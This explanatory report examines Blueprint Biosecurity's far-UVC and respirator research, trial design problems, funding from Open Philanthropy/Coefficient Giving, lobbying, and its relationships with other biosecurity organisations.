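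The lack of a regulator also weakens the incentive to produce that evidence. A drug company pays for trials because patents and the approval process keep competitors from using its results to sell the same product. A lamp maker has much less protection, so Williamson argued that rivals would free-ride on any firm's research. The low spending in 2023 fits his account. Bettle and Ruhl guessed that far-UVC research received $3 million to $4 million, with less than $2 million of it from industry. A commenter from the advocacy group 1Day Sooner replied that proper safety studies cost too much for such a small market. Free-riding is therefore only part of the explanation, since even a monopolist might hesitate to pay for large trials while sales are so low.

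### Cost and the example of fire safety

Swett estimates that far-UVC lamps for a classroom would cost just over $1,000 a year, including installation and electricity, or a little more than $30 a pupil in a class of 30. Perhaps tens of thousands of these lamps exist worldwide, and he thinks mass production could easily cut the price tenfold.

Damon Binder had argued that air filters were cheaper than the lamps, using a lamp price of $2,500. With the $500 lamp, Kaufman got a five-year cost of $53 for each eACH in the 30-square-metre room, the same as the cheapest filter. In a room eight times larger, he put the lamp at $230 and the filter at $848, assuming that people run noisy filters at half speed. At full speed the filter would cost about $424, still more than the lamp. Binder revised his post to include the cheaper lamp, though he thought Kaufman had exaggerated how much less effective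 filters are at lower speeds. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, which ultraviolet light does not.

Swett expects the first buyers to be people with a lot to lose from a cold, such as Olympic athletes, and institutions that can recover the cost, such as hospitals. A cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole schools or buildings to real or dummy lamps, would then give insurers a reason to reward installation. Fire safety also started with insurers, who refused to cover houses with wooden chimneys, charged more for dangerous buildings and supported fire brigades because fires cost them money. Liability and building codes came later. Governments and charities would help people who could not afford the lamps.

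The comparison is weakest at the insurance stage. A fire insurer pays for damage to the building it covers, so it profits directly from a safer chimney. When a pupil catches influenza at school, the costs fall on parents, employers and health insurers. Nobody can normally prove where the infection happened, which would also make lawsuits difficult. Swett partly acknowledges this when he asks whether large companies insure their own staff. He also wants trials to measure what each buyer cares about. Many American schools receive funding based on attendance, so a school trial should count absences.

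### Why a room is harder to test than a drug

In an antibiotic trial, researchers follow sick people and record whether they recover. A vaccine trial is harder because researchers have to wait for infections, but the vaccine goes wherever the person goes. A lamp protects people only while they are in the room. Swett says Williamson likes to point out that researchers in a lamp trial are testing a place instead of a person.

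In 1942 William Wells and his colleagues reported less measles and mumps among children in classrooms with ultraviolet light in the upper part of the room. Swett attributes the failure of later school trials to pupils infecting each other outside the treated rooms, such as on crowded school buses. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, a 2025 review, gives the same explanation.

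Suppose, for illustration, that lamps prevent 80 per cent of infections in a classroom, but children catch only 30 per cent of their infections there. Total infections then fall by 24 per cent. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a trial of the lamps would need about 11 times as many children as a trial of something that prevented 80 per cent of all infections. Classmates also infect one another, so 30 pupils in one room do not provide 30 independent results.

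Researchers studying tuberculosis avoided the problem by using guinea pigs, which had no other source of exposure. In a 2009 experiment that Eadie and colleagues describe, 35 per cent of the animals exposed to air from a tuberculosis ward became infected without ultraviolet light, compared with 9.5 per cent with it. This is good evidence that disinfecting air can prevent infection, but the experiment used the older lamps, and the animals, unlike people, could not be infected elsewhere.

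### The argument for going more slowly

Swett and Williamson both advised on Bettle and Ruhl's review for Founders Pledge, which came out before their own report. Bettle and Ruhl were optimistic about germicidal light but thought funders had become too attached to far-UVC, the newest kind. Upper-room lamps at 254 nanometres had decades of use and some evidence on infections, while far-UVC had no such evidence. Bettle and Ruhl advised donors to stay neutral about wavelength and to lobby governments for large trials instead of paying for individual studies.

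Blueprint has responded mainly through its later work. After two years of further research, Williamson wrote that he still considered far-UVC the most promising candidate for a "pandemic firewall", and his report's research priorities cover most of the reviewers' technical doubts. Two cases in the review also favour the newer lamps. Researchers in Bradford, England, planned to put upper-room lamps in ten schools but found suitable rooms in only two. In North Africa, a health system switched off newly installed conventional lamps after an accidental exposure caused a public outcry. Bettle and Ruhl accept that far-UVC needs extra safety studies to catch up, so there is little left to dispute about research. They object more to promoting far-UVC ahead of other lamps before the results are in.

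They disagree with Swett more seriously about speed. They used public forecasts to derive a chance of about 16 per cent that a biological catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, with most of the danger in later decades. They therefore think a few years' delay would do little harm compared with a scandal that permanently turned people against germicidal light. Swett thinks every day matters, because he expects a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within a few decades and also counts yearly influenza deaths. If ordinary pandemics and influenza count, delay does serious harm, but so does a botched introduction, and neither argument justifies skipping the safety work.

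### Where the research stands

AIR is a five-year programme, and its best-documented project is EXHALE, which tests far-UVC on droplets that people have breathed out. Blueprint awarded about $1 million to two teams in autumn 2025. One team, led by Joshua Santarpia at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, is studying influenza and the COVID-19 virus, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). The university expected first results in mid-2026. Neither team appears to have published results by early December.

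Two other trials avoid the school-bus problem in different ways. In La Paz, Bolivia, researchers will fit real or sham lamps above sinks in two hospitals and look for drug-resistant bacteria on surfaces and in the air, according to PreMiEr (2026), a research centre involved in the work. The trial's protocol, *The effects of Far-UVC irradiation on the presence and concentration of ESKAPEE pathogens* (Saber, Rojas and colleagues, 2026), lists as an author a Richard D. Williamson, probably the one at Blueprint. Because the trial measures bacteria rather than illness, infections caught elsewhere will not obscure its results, but it will not show whether fewer patients fall ill. A Canadian trial, described in the protocol *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (2024), does measure illness, and assigns parts of care homes to real or placebo lamps. Residents seldom go out, although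 staff who move between units could carry infections with them.

Blueprint's own step towards a large trial is a call named Far-UVC for Infection Reduction, which was open in January 2026 and asked only for a trial protocol. One applicant, Nnadi (2026), in *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, proposed nasal swabs as the main measure. Swabs can detect infections without symptoms, so they are better than absence records for learning whether the lamps work, though a school's finance office would care more about absences. Blueprint does not seem to have announced a winner by December 2026, so the trial meant to persuade insurers has yet to begin. Its designers may need the EXHALE results to choose the dose.

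## Who pays for it, and how does it fit among other biosecurity organisations?

Blueprint spends money on its own staff, on other people's research and on advocacy in Washington. Most of its recorded funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

| Date | Grant from Open Philanthropy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $50,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | $900,000 | General support |
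| May 2025 | About $7.1 million | Grants for Blueprint to pass on to others |
| May 2025 | $3.2 million | Policy advocacy |
| August 2025 | $6.4 million | Support over two years |

The five grants total about $17.7 million, roughly 95 per cent of it from 2025. Open Philanthropy's list of biosecurity grants includes the two early ones. The 2025 figures are less well documented. Longterm Wiki gives a total of about $1.85 million, which omits the 2025 grants and seems to include the $900,000 grant twice.

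### The early money

Open Philanthropy was a minor donor at first. Its August grant made up 2 per cent of the $2.58 million Blueprint took in during 2023, according to Grantable, a database built from American tax filings.

It is unclear who gave most of the rest. Grantable lists six gifts, all labelled 2024: $915,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $297,000 from Founders Pledge, $250,000 from Vanguard Charitable, $50,000 each from Good Ventures and Effective Ventures, and $25,000 from Manifold for Charity to test a fix for the ozone that far-UVC produces. The years may be slightly off, because Good Ventures funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving and its $50,000 looks like the August 2023 grant. But even if all six gifts arrived in 2023, about $1 million of that year's revenue would still have no known source.

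The Silicon Valley foundation and Vanguard Charitable also manage accounts for private donors, who recommend where the money goes, so the filing may not name the person who chose Blueprint. The $915,000 may include Open Philanthropy's $900,000. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Blueprint Biosecurity* lists a smaller gift of $78,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024.

In 2024 Blueprint spent $3.10 million and took in $1.83 million. Its assets fell from $2.04 million to $820,000, enough for about three months at that year's rate of spending. Without the 2025 grants, Swett would have had to find other donors quickly or shrink the organisation.

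### Why Founders Pledge and Longview gave

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has supported Blueprint partly through its fund for global catastrophic risks, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. In a report on such risks, Founders Pledge argues that the worst biological catastrophes would do disproportionate harm yet receive disproportionately little attention. The experts it interviewed emphasised Blueprint's focus on catastrophic pandemics and its influence on policy discussions about respirators and germicidal light. Founders Pledge also thought that Blueprint could make good use of much more money.

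Founders Pledge's recommendation mentions no doubts, although its own researchers had warned donors against becoming too attached to far-UVC. The recommendation was based largely on confidence in the team. Founders Pledge expected the far-UVC report in autumn 2024, but Blueprint did not release even the preprint until March 2025.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, paid for narrower research into how far-UVC affects eyes and indoor air. Its main concern about eyes was photokeratitis, a painful but temporary condition of the cornea that other kinds of lamps have caused when badly installed. Longview noted that every estimate of the harm from extra indoor ozone was based on a single 2016 paper about outdoor ozone. It suggested measuring ozone and fine particles in realistic rooms, repeating experiments that had given surprising results, and testing materials such as clay that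 might absorb ozone.

Longview chose Blueprint because it "may be the best-placed group in the world" to make sure the experiments answered the important questions. Longview's staff had read some of Blueprint's internal notes and found them more informative than anything else on some of these subjects. They were much less sure about the technology. Far-UVC might never be bright enough, in enough places, to slow the worst pandemics, and people might decline to install it for reasons unrelated to safety. The lamps also cost too much for most indoor spaces, a problem Longview expected companies to solve.

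Longview wanted the results partly to decide which far-UVC projects to support and how much to spend on the technology. An unfavourable result would therefore be useful to it, which is a healthy incentive for a funder of safety research.

### From writing reports to funding and lobbying

In 2024 Blueprint was still almost entirely a research and writing organisation. It made one grant that year, of $13,000 to Johns Hopkins University, and about a third of its spending went on pay for six staff members. Since then, according to UNMC, it has awarded about $1 million through EXHALE, and its detection call offers up to $5 million more. If both come out of the $7.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave Blueprint to pass on, they will use most of it. The staff has grown from four people to about 16, according to Longterm Wiki.

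As a funder, Blueprint has to manage conflicts of interest among a small group of specialists. SecureBio Detection helped to write the detection call and may also supply reviewers, and the call points applicants to SecureBio's data and software. Blueprint requires outside reviewers to sign nondisclosure agreements and to withdraw from any proposal in which they have a conflict. Blueprint alone makes the awards, and may make none. These rules guard against favouritism towards an applicant but don't remove SecureBio's influence over the call's questions. Still, Blueprint could hardly have written a good call without advice from people who do this monitoring.

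Blueprint lobbies through a separate organisation, Blueprint Biosecurity Action, probably for tax reasons. Blueprint filed its 2024 return as a private foundation, and American law puts a penalty tax on most lobbying by private foundations.

The lobbying firm Tarplin, Downs & Young (2025) took on Blueprint Biosecurity Action as a client in February 2025 and reported earning $60,000 from it between July and September for work on health preparedness and the federal budget. A second firm, Cornerstone Government Affairs, started in February 2026 and was hired to find policy and funding opportunities for respiratory protection and clean air, according to its *Lobbying Registration* (2026). Three of its five lobbyists on the account used to work for congressional appropriations committees, which decide how much money federal programmes receive. By May 2026 Blueprint Biosecurity Action also had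 its own entry in the U.S. Senate's register of lobbying organisations, with Blueprint's chief operating officer as the contact.

According to Longterm Wiki, the organisation spent $170,000 on lobbying in 2025, equal to about 5 per cent of the $3.2 million advocacy grant. Advocacy can also include work that does not legally count as lobbying, such as publishing reports and briefing officials.

Lobbying follows from Swett's view that only governments can protect a whole country, but it means a disappointing result from EXHALE would now weaken Blueprint's campaign in Congress as well as its research programme. It helps that university scientists run the experiments, and that Blueprint expects grantees under its detection call to publish their work.

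### Relying on one large funder

Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants were nearly four times Blueprint's total income in its first two years. Blueprint had enough money in the bank for a few months, and the grants allowed it to start funding a five-year research programme, including safety studies that no lamp maker had been willing to pay for.

They also left Blueprint financially exposed. The $6.4 million covers two years, ending around August 2027. That is $3.2 million a year, roughly what Blueprint spent in 2024, when it was smaller. Other known donors could not easily replace this money. Founders Pledge's $297,000 would have covered about five weeks of spending in 2024. Coefficient Giving has given a little over $260 million for biosecurity since about 2015, and close to 7 per cent of that has already gone to Blueprint.

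The two organisations also have close personal ties. Swett was advising Open Philanthropy shortly before he founded Blueprint. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists Andrew Snyder-Beattie as the managing director of its biosecurity fund. He sat on Blueprint's board until October 2024, the month Open Philanthropy made its $900,000 grant. Open Philanthropy's much larger grants came after he had left. Funders often take a board seat at a young organisation to oversee it. Swett is president of the board, and its other members in 2024 included his co-author Jassi Pannu and Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, which had published Swett's work.

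These ties could allow influence, but they are not evidence that anyone changed a finding. Blueprint's far-UVC report made ozone, the technology's most awkward side effect, a research priority, which is some evidence against such influence. Coefficient Giving also seems unlikely to press for flattering results, because it employs two people who have publicly questioned the enthusiasm for far-UVC. Damon Binder argued that air filters were cheaper, and Christian Ruhl co-wrote the Founders Pledge review.

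A funder can influence an organisation's choice of subjects by paying for some and not others, but Open Philanthropy may have chosen Blueprint because the two already agreed. Swett's interest in respirators and cleaner buildings goes back at least to the Apollo plan of January 2021, two and a half years before the first grant, and his work on detecting pathogens is older still.

### Who does what

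In a strategy published in October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle sort biosecurity work into four layers called Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat. Blueprint started in Withstand, which includes respirators and germicidal lamps, and has since expanded into Detect with its detection call.

Other organisations do much of the remaining biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio works on DNA synthesis security, which means making it harder to order the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense works on federal policy, and 1Day Sooner campaigns for clean indoor air. Companies such as Aerolamp make and sell the lamps.

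Blueprint overlaps most with SecureBio, which has worked on pandemic-proof PPE, reviewed the safety of far-UVC and monitored wastewater and nasal swabs for new pathogens. Lennart Justen, who is helping Swett to evaluate the detection proposals, co-wrote a 2023 far-UVC safety review that Longview cited in explaining its grant to Blueprint. SecureBio differs mainly in running a detection system itself, while Blueprint mostly works out which research is missing and pays others to do it. As Blueprint lobbies more, it will also overlap more with the Commission and 1Day Sooner.

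Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supports many of these groups. Its grants include $4.6 million to the Commission in 2025, $3 million to 1Day Sooner in 2025, and three grants to SecureBio worth $8 million. It has also paid for far-UVC work outside Blueprint, with about $755,000 for a study at the University of Pretoria and a $400,000 grant to Convergent Research that also covered detection and PPE. Sharing a funder lets the groups divide up the work instead of competing for donors. But it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks, since organisations with different funders might have asked harder questions. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind, most of the groups could be hurt at once.

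### Planning for the worst case or for every winter

Coefficient Giving's strategy has four "pillars": respirators, buildings hardened against germs, early detection and medical countermeasures. Blueprint now works on the first three and leaves vaccines and drugs mostly to others. Both organisations favour defences that work against an unknown germ. Blueprint based the standard in its respirator report on a feasible worst-case pathogen, which fits the priorities of a funder worried about catastrophe.

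Coefficient Giving and Swett differ more over ordinary illness. Coefficient Giving concentrates on risks from new technology, including the possibility of human extinction. In its 2026 call for proposals, it asked for work on preventing engineered biological threats and responding if prevention fails, and warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. Swett also worries about engineered pathogens, but his public case for far-UVC relies heavily on preventing colds, influenza and another pandemic like COVID-19.

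*Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) introduced Intercept, a newer and much larger philanthropic fund with $500 million devoted to making colds and flu rare. Charlie Petty appears to be the same person whom Blueprint's 2024 filing lists as a director. Intercept will support air cleaning, including filters and far-UVC, as well as shots, sprays or pills that each protect against many respiratory viruses. It could become a second major funder of Blueprint's field. Its founders make much the same comparison with clean water as Swett does.

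They combine the two approaches because neither is likely to reach enough people alone. Stopping a virus with an R of 3 means blocking two thirds of its transmission. A product that protected 90 per cent of its users, and that 60 per cent of people took, would block only 54 per cent. Each patient would then infect about 1.4 others, and cleaner air would have to block roughly 28 per cent of the remaining transmission, a far more realistic target for lamps in public buildings than two thirds. But if someone engineered a virus to evade the product, cleaner air and respirators would have to block the full two thirds, so a plan adequate for ordinary winters could fail in the case that worries Coefficient Giving most.

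The difference also affects what to buy first. At the prices Blueprint and its allies use, $40 million would provide reusable respirators for at least a million essential workers, or far-UVC lamps in nearly 40,000 classrooms for a year. The respirators would not help with this winter's flu, but they could help maintain food and electricity supplies during a catastrophe. The lamps might start to pay for themselves immediately, but they would protect only the people in those classrooms. A funder concerned mainly with the worst case should buy the respirators first. Blueprint has broader aims, so it has reason to want both.
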